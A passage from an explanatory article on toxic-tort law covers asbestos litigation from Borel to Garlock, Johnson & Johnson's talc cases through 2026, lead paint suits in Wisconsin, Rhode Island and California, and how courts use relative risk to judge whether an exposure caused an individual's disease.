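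The companies also argued that Borel knew the dust was bad for him, and that his employers should have protected him. The judges distinguished knowing that dust is a nuisance from knowing that it can kill. They held that insulation was useful enough that selling it might be reasonable, but that a worker was entitled to decide for himself whether to take a fatal risk, so he had to be told about it. No manufacturer had printed any caution before 1964, and the cautions that then appeared did not mention death. The judges also held that a manufacturer could not leave the warning to a contractor and assume that it would reach the workers.

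Borel still had to prove causation. He had used many companies' products on many sites over 33 years. Each exposure could have added to the damage, and no doctor could tell which ones had. If the law had required him to show how much harm each company did, he would have lost to all of them. Instead, the court let the jury infer that every defendant whose insulation he had regularly used had contributed. Because nobody could divide the injury into shares, each company was liable for all of it, under a rule called joint and several liability. This lets a plaintiff collect the full sum from any one defendant, which may then try to recover part of it from the others. The judges took the rule from a 1952 Texas case in which leaks from two companies' pipelines had ruined one man's fishing lake.

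The Fifth Circuit decided the appeal on 10 September 1973, 37 years after Borel's first exposure, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 1974. Latency, counted to his diagnosis in 1969, was roughly 33 years, and the legal lag from diagnosis to decision was a little over four. That lag was short for a case that had to establish new law, but the timing of Borel's illness helped him. A workmate with the same disease in 1945 could not have relied on Selikoff's studies or on strict product liability, which Texas courts had not yet adopted.

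### From one widow to 730,000 claimants

Asbestos suits were still expensive after *Borel*. A lawyer had to pay for scientific experts and investigate where each client had worked and whose products he had handled. The manufacturers fought hard at first, and in many states they could also argue that the time limit for suing had run out, because courts there counted it from the exposure.

By the mid-1980s, plaintiffs' lawyers near shipyards and petrochemical plants had found a cheaper way to pursue claims, according to *Asbestos Litigation*, a 2005 study by RAND, an American research organisation. The lawyers filed hundreds of claims together and negotiated over the whole group. The company paid something on the weak claims and in return could settle the strong ones for a manageable amount. Some companies paid a few hundred dollars on almost every claim without looking closely at it, because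 a defence would have cost more. The lawyers found clients by arranging mass X-ray screenings at or near workplaces. The growth in claims suggests that tobacco companies had good reason to refuse to settle.

Asbestos litigation became concentrated in a few law firms. Ten firms filed a quarter of the new claims against the major defendants in 1985 and three-quarters in 1995. A firm this large could spread the cost of experts over thousands of clients and reuse what it had learned, which the lone lawyers in the early tobacco cases could not do.

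Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still profitable and had a positive net worth, but it faced about 16,500 suits and expected tens of thousands more. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against a company while it works out a plan for its debts. Johns-Manville's debts were unusual because many of the people it would owe had already breathed in asbestos fibres but did not know they would fall ill.

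The solution was a trust, which the company funded with cash, insurance money and a large block of its shares. The court ordered everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, including people not yet sick, to apply to the trust. The business continued without the liability. In 1994, Congress added a version of this arrangement to bankruptcy law, requiring that 75% of the current asbestos claimants who vote support the plan.

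The Manville trust started paying claims in full in 1988 and had almost run out of cash by 1990. Its planners had expected no more than about 100,000 claims in total, but it received more than that within a few years. It resumed payments in 1995 at 10% of each claim's value and cut the rate to 5% in 2001. Under its 2002 schedule, a standard mesothelioma claim was valued at $350,000, so the patient received $17,500. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that the median asbestos trust paid 25% of a claim's value. Patients may apply to several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent, so a low rate at one trust does not necessarily mean little compensation overall.

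About twenty defendants tried to end the lawsuits through one large settlement with leading plaintiffs' lawyers, which would have covered all future claims against the group. The Supreme Court rejected this deal in 1997 and a similar one with another manufacturer in 1999. In the 1997 case, the justices objected that the same representatives had bargained both for people who were already ill, who wanted generous payments immediately, and for people who might fall ill decades later, who needed the money to last.

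After these rulings, the number of claims rose sharply. Some large defendants received three to five times as many in 2000 as in the early 1990s. RAND counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002 and at least 8,400 defendants. The defendants included companies in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. At least 73 companies with substantial numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, almost half of them since 2000.

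By the end of 2002, companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion:

| Where the money went | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence costs, including disputes with insurers and other defendants | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other legal costs | $19 billion | 27% |
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

The claimants' share averages about $41,000 each, but that average covers both patients dying of mesothelioma and people whose breathing was normal. RAND could not determine how the payments compared with what the injuries had cost the claimants. It noted that administrative schemes such as workers' compensation deliver benefits at considerably lower cost than lawsuits. The expense of a lawsuit is supposed to be justified because each case is examined individually, but lawyers and courts had largely stopped doing that in asbestos cases.

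### Healthy claimants, distant defendants and Garlock

Critics accepted that the early manufacturers deserved to pay but objected to later lawsuits. More than 90% of the new claims around 2000 came from people without cancer. RAND found some evidence that most of them had no current impairment: they had scarring or other changes in or around the lungs but could still live normally. A Cato Institute article describes textile factories with asbestos-lined ventilation systems, where many workers had scars that might be due to asbestos. Few were impaired, yet each might sue as many as 50 companies.

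Some of the lung scarring that plaintiffs claimed may not have existed. In 2004 Gitlin and colleagues had six independent specialists reread 492 X-rays that doctors hired by plaintiffs' lawyers had already read. The first doctors had reported abnormal lung tissue in 96% of the X-rays, while the specialists reported it in under 5%. Differences in judgement cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. RAND also found that an influential 1982 forecast of mesothelioma closely matched the cases that later occurred, which suggests that claims surged because of changes in who sued rather than an unexpected wave of disease.

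As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to what the American Academy of Actuaries (2006) calls peripheral defendants, such as distributors, owners of buildings that contained asbestos, and makers of products that sealed the fibres inside another material. These companies were worth suing because, under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, any one of them could owe the whole award. RAND warned that making a company pay heavily for a small part in the harm is unfair, and that companies have less reason to be careful if what they pay has little to do with what they did.

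In the healthy claimants' defense, badly designed deadlines caused part of the overreach, though they do not excuse the X-ray readings. In most states, a worker who learned that he had scarring had only a year or two to sue, and under the traditional rule he could sue only once. If he waited until he had cancer, he might be too late. The law therefore pushed people to claim before they were ill. Where courts and legislatures changed the rules, the problem shrank. Many states let a claimant sue again if cancer developed. Some courts set up inactive lists, on which a healthy person could register a claim and leave it until he became ill, and in 2004 Ohio passed a law requiring medical evidence of impairment. Claims from people without cancer fell substantially in 2004 and 2005.

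Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made gaskets and packing that contained asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 2010 after years of settling mesothelioma cases in the ordinary courts. It argued that it had paid too much because claimants and their lawyers had concealed the claimants' exposure to far dustier insulation from companies that were already bankrupt.

Judge George Hodges allowed Garlock to investigate fifteen cases it had already resolved. In January 2014, he found that lawyers had withheld evidence of other exposures in all fifteen. On average, the plaintiffs disclosed exposure to the products of about two bankrupt companies while suing Garlock, then filed claims with about nineteen trusts. In a California case that ended in a $9 million verdict, a Navy veteran's lawyers told the jury that he had not worked around a particularly dangerous type of insulation. They later filed fourteen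 trust claims, several of them against makers of that type. Hodges concluded that past settlements were no guide to what Garlock owed. He estimated its liability for present and future mesothelioma claims at $125 million, while the claimants' representatives had asked for at least $1 billion.

Plaintiffs' lawyers answered that Garlock had picked the fifteen cases from the thousands it had settled, so those cases could not show how common the practice was. They also pointed out that a trust may pay someone for having worked at a listed site, even if he cannot remember whose products he handled and so could not honestly name them in court. The first point is fair, though Garlock had identified about 200 more cases with similar discrepancies. The second could explain some of the gap between two companies named in court and nineteen in trust claims, but not the denials in the California case.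 Garlock eventually agreed to a trust of $480 million, nearly four times the judge's estimate of its liability.

### Talc, from 2009 to 2026

The most prominent current dispute is over baby powder. Talc is a soft mineral that sometimes forms in the same rock as asbestos, and tens of thousands of people claim that the talc in Johnson & Johnson's powder gave them cancer. They rely partly on the company's internal test records. The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused anyone's illness. It stopped selling talc-based powder in the United States in 2020 and in the rest of the world in 2023.

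Most of the claims are about ovarian cancer, for which the evidence is much weaker than for mesothelioma. Cramer and colleagues first reported a link with talc in 1982, and Deane Berg, a patient in South Dakota, filed the first suit in 2009. The jury in her case found the company negligent but awarded her no damages. In 2020 O'Brien and colleagues combined four studies that had followed 252,745 women. Those who had used powder on their genitals were 8% more likely to develop ovarian cancer, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

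Johnson & Johnson tried to resolve the claims through bankruptcy without going bankrupt itself. In 2021 it moved its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in early 2023 because the subsidiary had its parent's money behind it and so was not in financial distress. The company immediately tried again, offering $8.9 billion, and a judge dismissed that case too. A judge in Texas rejected a third attempt in March 2025, partly because of irregularities in how lawyers had collected their clients' votes on the plan. The attempts held up the litigation for more than three years, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026).

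Juries have since reached different verdicts. On 5 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury cleared Johnson & Johnson in a suit over three women who died of ovarian cancer. The Straits Times' *Johnson & Johnson beats lawsuit alleging that talc caused 3 women's cancer* (2026) also reports that the company had won in Oklahoma the week before, and that an earlier jury had ordered it to pay two women $40 million.

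The mesothelioma cases have also had mixed results. That June, a Minnesota judge let stand a $65.5 million award to a 37-year-old mother (Law360, *J&J Can't Get New Trial In $65.5M Minn. Talc Cancer Case*). In July, an Illinois appeals court upheld a $45 million verdict, which Bilyk (2026) criticises in *Court OKs $45M verdict in talc asbestos case* for including $30 million for a shortened life. In September, a jury in Plymouth, Massachusetts, decided that the powder should have carried a warning but had not caused a woman's fatal cancer (Fisher, 2026, *J&J wins trial over Massachusetts woman's talc lawsuit*). In November, another Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million because talc had caused a patient's mesothelioma, but nothing for the death of the patient, who also had a heart condition (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*).

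The roughly 69,000 federal ovarian cancer cases over talc came close to failing in the summer of 2026 over specific causation, meaning whether talc caused a particular woman's cancer. Two experts for the plaintiffs testified in May that they could not completely rule out other causes. The lawyers in the test cases then withdrew both experts. On 22 July Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh ordered all the plaintiffs to explain by 19 November why she should not dismiss their claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that this would be unfair to the thousands of women who were not in the test cases. Nayer's *Massive J&J Talc Powder Case Moves Towards Finale* reports that they meant to bring the experts back.

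Within a week, the company announced that it would pay $5.5 billion to end the remaining claims. At least 95% of the claimants must take part, and the company will pay no more than $3 billion in 2027 and nothing further before 2028 (Everson, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson commits $5.5bn to end remaining talc litigation*). If 69,000 women shared the money equally, each would get about $80,000 before legal fees. Johnson & Johnson had already settled about 95% of the suits over mesothelioma, a disease that itself suggests asbestos exposure. Ovarian cancer doesn't suggest it as clearly, and the proposal offers a patient with that disease money without any court having decided whether talc made her ill.

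### Which date to count from

How long asbestos lawsuits took to succeed depends on the starting point. The *Borel* appeal came 43 years after the 1930 report on textile workers, but only nine years after Selikoff's study of cancer in insulation workers. The companies preferred the later date. The Fifth Circuit in effect chose the earlier one, reasoning that an expert who knew asbestos harmed weavers should have checked whether it also harmed the people installing it.

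| Event | Date | Years after 1930 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merewether and Price report on textile workers | 1930 | 0 |
| Selikoff's study of deaths among insulation workers | 1964 | 34 |
| First insulation worker's suit against manufacturers (Tomplait, lost at trial in 1969) | 1966 | 36 |
| Borel sues | October 1969 | 39 |
| Appeals court upholds the Borel verdict | September 1973 | 43 |
| Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy | August 1982 | 52 |
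| Manville trust begins to pay | 1988 | 58 |
| Supreme Court rejects the second of two broad settlements | 1999 | 69 |
| Garlock decision on concealed exposures | January 2014 | 84 |
| Judge rejects Johnson & Johnson's third bankruptcy plan | March 2025 | 95 |
| Johnson & Johnson proposes a $5.5 billion talc settlement | July 2026 | 96 |

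## Why did most lawsuits over lead paint fail?

Most lawsuits over lead paint failed because the paint was decades old and nobody could tell who had made it. Doctors described children poisoned by household lead paint more than a century ago, but no manufacturer had lost a lawsuit over a poisoned child by 1978, when the United States banned the paint for homes, and few have lost one since. The one large success came in California, where local governments sued over the condition of the housing rather than over any child's injury. They settled in 2019 for $305 million, a tiny fraction of what the tobacco and asbestos companies have paid.

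| Event | Date | Years after 1904 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queensland doctor reports children poisoned by dust from painted walls | 1904 | 0 |
| American sales of white lead peak | 1922 | 18 |
| US bans lead paint for homes | 1978 | 74 |
| Appeals court rejects a Boston child's suit (Santiago) | 1993 | 89 |
| Rhode Island jury finds three manufacturers liable | February 2006 | 102 |
| Rhode Island's highest court reverses the verdict | July 2008 | 104 |
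| California judge orders three companies to pay $1.15 billion | 2014 | 110 |
| Wisconsin jury awards three young men $2 million each | 2019 | 115 |
| California case settles for $305 million | July 2019 | 115 |
| Appeals court reverses the Wisconsin awards | April 2021 | 117 |

### What doctors and manufacturers knew

White lead, or lead carbonate, is a powder that manufacturers used as a pigment. Until the 1940s, lead paint could be as much as half lead. The paint crumbles with age, and windows and doors grind it into dust as they open and close. Small children swallow the dust when they put their hands in their mouths, and they also eat paint flakes, which taste sweet. The lead they swallow permanently damages their brains.

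The California Court of Appeal's decision in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017) reviews the early medical reports. In 1895 a San Francisco doctor described a child poisoned by paint she had scratched off her crib. In 1904 a doctor in Queensland, Australia, traced several poisonings to dust from painted walls and railings, and found the dust even where the paint was in good condition. A widely used American textbook repeated his findings in 1907. In 1922 Queensland banned lead paint from places that young children could reach.

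Manufacturers knew of the danger too. In 1900 Sherwin-Williams, which called itself the largest paint manufacturer in the world, published an article in its internal magazine calling white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and noting that it tends to crumble off the surface. In July 1904 the company's monthly magazine reported a French expert's opinion that lead paint was poisonous to a house's occupants as well as its painters. In two California newspapers that year, Sherwin-Williams advertised a line of house paint, some of which contained white lead, for "inside" use.

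In 1910 a congressman proposed that every package of white lead carry a skull and crossbones. He told a House committee that France had already banned white lead altogether. A lawyer for nearly all American paint manufacturers answered that the label would "create a fear on the part of the consumer", and the bill failed. Baltimore banned lead paint indoors in 1951. In 1955 a voluntary industry standard limited interior paint to 1% lead. Congress barred lead paint from federally funded housing in 1971, seven years before the general ban.

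Historians who have testified for opposite sides disagree about what this record proves. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, witnesses for the governments that sued, argue in *Deceit and Denial* (2002) that the industry knew early in the twentieth century that its paint was poisoning children, but kept promoting it and played down the danger. Peter English, a paediatrician and historian who has been an expert witness for the companies, argues in *Old Paint* (2001) that people who make this charge are judging the past by later knowledge. In his account, doctors before the Second World War saw childhood lead poisoning as an occasional, severe illness of children who chewed cribs and toys. He argues that they came to understand the danger of lead paint on decaying walls in poor housing only around the 1950s, and the harm from small doses even later.

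Defence experts made a similar argument at the California trial. They pointed out that no blood test for lead existed before the 1930s. In 1970 the US Surgeon General treated 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as a sign of excessive exposure, and by 2012 the federal reference value was 5. One expert testified that nobody recognised until 1974 that children swallow lead from household dust.

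The testimony about dust is hard to reconcile with the Queensland report of 1904. English's claim about small doses is better supported, since researchers did not understand the effects of levels below 10 micrograms well until about 2005. But a company could know that lead paint was unsafe in a nursery without foreseeing the loss of a few IQ points. National Lead (now NL Industries), which made Dutch Boy paint, knew by the late 1920s that children who chewed painted objects could die. In 1929 it published a colouring book in which the Dutch Boy helps children paint their playroom with white lead.

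### Old walls and unknown makers

Lead paint plaintiffs had trouble showing which company's lead had harmed them. A child who swallows lead can have a high blood lead level soon afterwards, but the paint was usually sold long before the child was born. By then the painter may be dead, the receipts lost, and the wall covered in several layers of paint from different decades. White lead from one company was interchangeable with white lead from another, and some manufacturers sold their pigment to rival paint companies. An asbestos worker may fall ill forty years after breathing the fibres, but Clarence Borel could at least remember which brands of insulation he had handled.

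Plaintiffs also struggle to prove that paint caused the injury. Lead lowers intelligence and weakens attention, but so do many other things, and few toddlers have taken a baseline IQ test. Children also took in lead from petrol fumes, soil and water pipes. Average blood lead levels in American children have fallen by about 90% since the 1970s, and a defence expert in California argued that paint had very little effect on levels across whole communities.

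The landlord is also much easier to find than the manufacturer and is responsible for the state of the walls. Manufacturers argued that their paint was harmless if the owner maintained it and repainted every few years, though their own expert conceded that repainting often means sanding or scraping, which makes dust. In 2007, New Jersey's highest court rejected a suit by towns and cities against the manufacturers, partly because the state's legislature had made owners responsible for lead paint in homes.

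*Santiago v. Sherwin-Williams* was one of the first suits by a poisoned child against the manufacturers. Monica Santiago, who was born in 1972 and grew up in a Boston house built in 1917, sued five of them in 1987. She could not identify which company's pigment was on her walls, so she asked the court to divide the damages by market share. A federal appeals court refused in 1993. She could not show when the paint had been applied between 1917 and 1970, and some of the companies had not been in the business throughout that period. Without a date, the judges reasoned, a company's market share was a poor measure of how much of the harm it had caused.

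### Wisconsin opens the door and closes it

Wisconsin's highest court was more generous to plaintiffs. Steven Thomas, who swallowed lead paint in two childhood homes, sued his former landlords and several pigment manufacturers. The lower courts held that because he had recovered money from the landlords, he didn't need a special rule against the manufacturers. In 2005 the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed and let him sue any company that had made or marketed white lead while his houses stood, unless the company could prove that its pigment had not reached them. The manufacturers objected that this could make them liable for sales many decades old, but in the majority's view they were asking to be excused because "they got away with it for too long".

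Thomas lost his case, although one dissenting judge had predicted that plaintiffs would find it nearly impossible to lose. The jury found unanimously for the manufacturers, according to Jones Day (2021), the law firm that represents Sherwin-Williams. In 2009 the Wisconsin Supreme Court also ruled out claims that white lead was defectively designed, because white lead cannot be made without lead. The legislature abolished the Thomas rule in 2011, but about 170 people had already sued, and a federal court held that the state could not eliminate their claims.

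Three of them, Glenn Burton, Ravon Owens and Cesar Sifuentes, went to trial first, in 2019. They had grown up in Milwaukee houses built between 1899 and 1922, and as small children they had between 31 and 53 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. A doctor testified that each had lost at least ten IQ points to lead. National Lead settled before the trial. The jury ordered DuPont, Sherwin-Williams and a third company to pay each man $2 million. The trial judge, Lynn Adelman, then cut Burton's award to $800,000, because the doctor had conceded that Burton lost six of the ten points before he moved into the house his case was about.

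In April 2021 a federal appeals court overturned all three awards. Judge St. Eve (2021), in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company*, found several errors in how Adelman had applied Wisconsin law:

- The Thomas rule covered companies only as makers of pigment. DuPont had made white lead for just seven years, but the jury could also hold it liable for four decades of selling paint that contained other companies' pigment.
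- The jury could find Sherwin-Williams negligent without finding any defect in its product.
- The companies had no duty to warn, because the people looking after these children in the 1990s and early 2000s already knew that eating paint chips was dangerous.
- The doctor's estimate of lost IQ points was not reliable enough for the jury to hear.

The appeals court's ruling on warnings ended nearly all the remaining cases. Adelman had considered what ordinary paint buyers knew between 1910 and 1947, when Sherwin-Williams was making the pigment, but the appeals court considered what the children's own caregivers knew half a century later. When the cases returned to Adelman, the other plaintiffs offered evidence that parents in the 1990s knew about paint chips but not about invisible dust. In *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin,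 he declined to reopen the question and ruled for the manufacturers on every claim. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of all but three of the individual cases two years later, according to Lexis Legal News' *7th circuit affirms dismissal of most lead paint cases in sprawling litigation* (2024).

The court's choice of date is questionable, because a warning on the tin in 1920 might have kept the lead off a Milwaukee mother's wall, even if warning her in 1998 might well have changed nothing. Under the court's approach, a manufacturer can sell a product without warning of its danger and escape liability once public health officials have publicized the danger. Tobacco companies had used a similar pair of defences against smokers, arguing that the danger was unforeseeable until it became common knowledge. The lead companies' best answer is that nobody can show that painters in 1920 would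 have heeded a warning.

### Rhode Island's verdict

A public nuisance, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a government can sue to have it removed. This kind of claim was attractive in lead paint cases because a state could treat all the old paint in its housing as a single hazard, without proving whose pigment was in which house or what it had done to a particular child.

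Rhode Island sued on this theory in 1999. The first trial ended in 2002 with a hung jury. In February 2006 a second jury found that the combined presence of lead pigment in buildings across the state was a public nuisance (recounted by the trial judge, Silverstein, in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc*, 2007). It held Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium Holdings responsible. This was the first time a jury had found pigment manufacturers liable for a public nuisance, and the clean-up would have cost an estimated $2.4 billion (Goodwin, *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim*, 2008).

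The state's Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 1 July 2008, by four votes to none. "[P]ublic nuisance law simply does not provide a remedy for this harm," the judges wrote, as quoted in JURIST's *Lead paint makers not liable for causing public nuisance* (2008). They gave two reasons. First, a public right covers things people share, such as air, water or a highway, and poisonings in private homes, however many, do not interfere with such a right. Second, a defendant must control the thing causing the harm when the harm occurs, and these companies had lost control of their pigment when they sold it. They concluded that the trial judge should have dismissed the case when it began nine years earlier, before either of its two trials.

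In *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island Made the Right Decision* (2008), the law professor Anthony Sebok praised the ruling as well reasoned. The highest courts of New Jersey and Missouri had rejected similar suits the year before. The Rhode Island judges thought a complaint about a dangerous product belonged in product liability law. That is the tidier view of the law, but it sent the victims back to a kind of claim that normally required them to name the manufacturer, which they could not do.

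### The California case

Santa Clara County filed its suit in 2000. Other counties and cities joined until the case covered ten jurisdictions, including Los Angeles County, San Francisco and Oakland. A trial judge dismissed the nuisance claim, but an appeals court revived it in 2006. To win, the governments would have to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the hazard this would create. Making the paint, selling it or failing to warn about it would not be enough.

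Judge James Kleinberg heard the evidence without a jury in the summer of 2013. He cleared DuPont and Atlantic Richfield. In 2014 he ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. ConAgra, a food company, had inherited the liabilities of a paint manufacturer called Fuller. Under the plan, workers would replace windows and doors coated in lead paint, stabilise the paint on walls rather than strip all of it, repair leaks that might loosen it, and cover or remove contaminated soil. Homeowners could decide whether to take part.

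The companies appealed, and the Court of Appeal ruled in November 2017. It held that "actual knowledge" required a company to have known of the danger, a stricter test than the one in *Borel*, which presumed that manufacturers knew what researchers had published. The court still found enough evidence in the congressional hearing of 1910, a 1914 speech in which a paint industry official called lead dust in a room "very dangerous", and warnings that a trade association gave its members in the 1930s. The hearing and the speech concerned people breathing dust, not children swallowing it, but the judges reasoned that a company aware of a serious risk to adults must have realised that children were in at least as much danger. That inference was reasonable, but the evidence did not compel it, and the governments were helped by the rule that appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact.

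The judges were more sceptical about the advertisements. They set aside many of the hundreds they reviewed because these promoted only exterior paint, a brand in general, or a paint that nobody had shown to contain lead, but the rest still provided enough evidence against the companies. Fuller's 1931 brochure gave directions for using its lead paint indoors. The evidence against National Lead included its colouring book and a 1950 handbook that recommended white lead for interior surfaces. Against Sherwin-Williams, the court relied mainly on the 1904 advertisements and the company's part in an industry campaign that promoted lead paint for windows and doors, among other uses.

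The companies objected that nobody had found their paint in any particular house. The court answered that they were liable for promoting lead paint, so it did not matter whose paint a persuaded customer had bought. Each company's promotion had to be a "substantial factor" in creating the hazard, but in California even a fairly minor contribution can meet that test. Each company was liable for all of the harm because none had shown how to divide it.

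The three companies did win one large point on appeal, because the governments had no evidence that any of them promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. Kleinberg's order had covered homes built up to 1980, but the Court of Appeal refused to assume that the earlier promotion had continued to have an effect for another thirty years. It limited the fund to homes built before 1951, which excluded most of the houses in the original order.

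California's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2018, according to a later update to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017). The companies meanwhile backed a ballot measure to make taxpayers fund the clean-up, then withdrew it. The trial court recalculated the clean-up fund at $409 million, the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the three companies settled for $305 million in July 2019.

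The ten jurisdictions had roughly 1.5 million homes built before 1950, so the settlement comes to about $200 per home. Not all of these homes need work, but replacing the windows in one house costs far more than $200. None of the money compensated children who had already been poisoned.

### Why promotion was enough in California but not in Rhode Island

The two states disagreed mainly about what a public nuisance is. California's statute defines it broadly, so anything "injurious to health" can qualify if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Court of Appeal held that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children, and said that housing, like water and electricity, is something a community cannot do without. Rhode Island's judges relied on older case law and regarded the housing only as a large number of private homes.

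Control mattered just as much. Rhode Island's court required that a defendant had controlled the pigment when it hurt the children. That ruled out a company that had sold it fifty years before, even if the company had known of the danger and promoted the pigment. California's court asked whether a defendant had helped to create the hazard. Under that test, proof that a company knew of the danger and promoted the pigment in 1931 can help make it liable for the hazard to a child living in the house today.

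Business groups warned the California court that companies could face unlimited liability for products they had sold lawfully. Comparing housing to a water supply is a stretch, because a family's bedroom is not open to the public as a river is. But the California rule covers only companies that promoted lead paint for interiors while knowing it was dangerous, which limits that risk, perhaps too much. A company that knew lead paint was poisoning children and kept selling it for interiors would have owed nothing if it had never recommended that use.

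## How do courts handle an injury with a statistical cause, an unknown maker or a late claim?

Courts mostly relax the ordinary rules of proof in these cases, but they disagree about how far to go. Many American courts accept that a product probably caused a plaintiff's disease if it more than doubles the risk. Some states let a plaintiff who cannot name the manufacturer collect from several companies according to their market shares. Most states start the time limit for suing on the day the victim could have learned of the injury, but some add a final deadline that can pass before anyone is ill.

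### From a group to one patient

Suppose that 100 people in a large workforce would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and that dust in the factory multiplies everyone's risk by the relative risk, RR. The number of cases rises to 100 × RR. The dust accounts for the excess, which is 100 × RR minus the original 100. Dividing the excess by the total gives the share of the cases that the dust caused:

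probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Nobody can tell which patients make up the excess. If a court knows nothing else about a patient, the probability that the dust caused her cancer equals the excess as a share of all the patients.

A plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives exactly 50% when the relative risk is 2, because the exposure then adds as many cases as there would have been without it. As Green and colleagues explain, some courts therefore let a jury find for the plaintiff when sound studies show that the exposure more than doubles the risk. Some also treat doubling as a minimum.

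*Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) gives the example of a smoker with lung cancer. With a relative risk of 20, the formula gives 19/20, or 95%. Out of 20 such smokers, about one would have developed the disease anyway, but all 20 can prove causation.

With a relative risk of 1.4, the formula gives 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. If researchers expected 100 cases among the people exposed and counted 140, the product caused about 40 of them. But each of the 140 patients has only a 29% chance of being one of the 40, so all of them lose their suits and the company pays nothing. Above the threshold, the company can have to pay for cases it didn't cause. If 250 people fall ill instead of 100, all 250 can win, although the product caused only 150 of the illnesses.

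This leaves a gap in deterrence. A manufacturer may never owe anything for a product that raises a common risk by 40% for millions of users, even though that product can kill far more people than one that multiplies a rare risk by ten in a small trade.

Applying the formula to studies of tobacco, asbestos and talc gives very different results:

| Exposure and disease | Relative risk | Share of cases caused by the exposure |
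| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking and lung cancer (cohort studies, 1964) | 10.8 | 91% |
| Insulation work and cancer of the lung or its lining (Selikoff, 1964) | 6.8 | 85% |
| Genital use of powder and ovarian cancer (O'Brien, 2020) | 1.08 | 7% |

The talc figure could be due to chance, in which case the formula does not apply, because it can be used only once researchers have established general causation.

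Courts could instead make damages proportional to the probability of causation. Each of the 140 patients would then receive 29% of full damages, and the company would pay the equivalent of 40 full awards, which matches the harm it did. The law review article *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* mentions a proposal of this kind among several that courts had not adopted. Proportional damages would deter companies better than a threshold does, but they would compensate people badly, because the 40 patients whom the company injured would get less than a third of their losses and the other 100 would be paid for cancers it did not cause. The rule would also invite lawsuits over very small risks, since any ovarian cancer patient who had used talc could ask for 7% of her damages.

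### Why the formula can be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula can understate the probability of causation. Their main objection concerns diseases that an exposure brings forward. Suppose a dust gave cancer only to people who would have developed it anyway, but ten years early. A study that counted cases over whole lifetimes would find the same number with and without the dust. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero, even though the dust made every one of these patients fall ill when they did.

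*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* makes the same point with two pairs of twins. In one pair, the exposed twin dies first and the unexposed twin dies later, both before the study ends. Both twins in the other pair survive the study. By the end, half of the exposed twins and half of the unexposed twins are dead, so the exposure appears harmless even though it shortened a life.

The objection matters legally because courts normally count hastening an injury as causing it, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Green and colleagues write that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, studies of groups cannot separate cases that an exposure hastened from cases that would never have occurred without it. A company can fairly argue that it should pay less for bringing an illness forward by a year than for causing it outright, but that argument concerns only the size of the award,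 and a plaintiff who fails to prove causation gets no award.

A different problem arises if an exposure helps some people and harms others. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary trial of aspirin. Of every 100 people with a headache, 12 recover without aspirin and 30 recover with it. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, it cured 18 of the 30, or 60%, which is what the formula gives for a ratio of 2.5. But aspirin may prevent recovery in the 12 who would have recovered without it. In that case, it cured all 30 of the people who took it and recovered. The trial's results fit both possibilities, so the probability that aspirin cured a particular person who took it and recovered is between 60% and 100%.

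The formula therefore gives a minimum probability of causation, provided that the study is sound and the patient resembles the people in it. A relative risk above 2 shows that causation is more likely than not, but a judge should not treat a lower one, such as 1.4, as proof that the product probably did not cause the injury. A plaintiff with a relative risk below 2 and no other evidence still loses, because she has the burden of proof.

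### Evidence about the individual

An average can hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which the overall relative risk is 1.5, but a tenth of the population has a relative risk of 5 and everyone else has a relative risk of 1.1. The average implies a 33% probability of causation, while the true figure is 80% for the vulnerable tenth and about 9% for the rest. If a test could identify the vulnerable people, they should win their cases and the others should lose.

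A plaintiff can also raise the probability of causation by ruling out other causes. Suppose a chemical has a relative risk of 1.6, and inherited mutations explain half of the cases that occur without it. For every 100 ordinary cases, the chemical adds 60, so the probability of causation starts at 60/160, or 38%. A plaintiff who tests negative for the mutations can exclude 50 of the ordinary cases. This raises her probability to 60/110, or 55%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard.

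Two exposures may both be causes of the same cancer, so tobacco and asbestos companies that blame each other may both be right. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten and asbestos by about five. Someone exposed to both has at least 50 times the ordinary risk. If an asbestos worker with lung cancer had not smoked, he would have had five times the ordinary risk instead of 50, so the probability that smoking was a cause is 90%. If he had smoked but not been exposed to asbestos, he would have had ten times the risk, so the probability that asbestos was a cause is 80%. As Dawid and colleagues point out, such probabilities can add up to more than 100%, because one cause does not exclude another.

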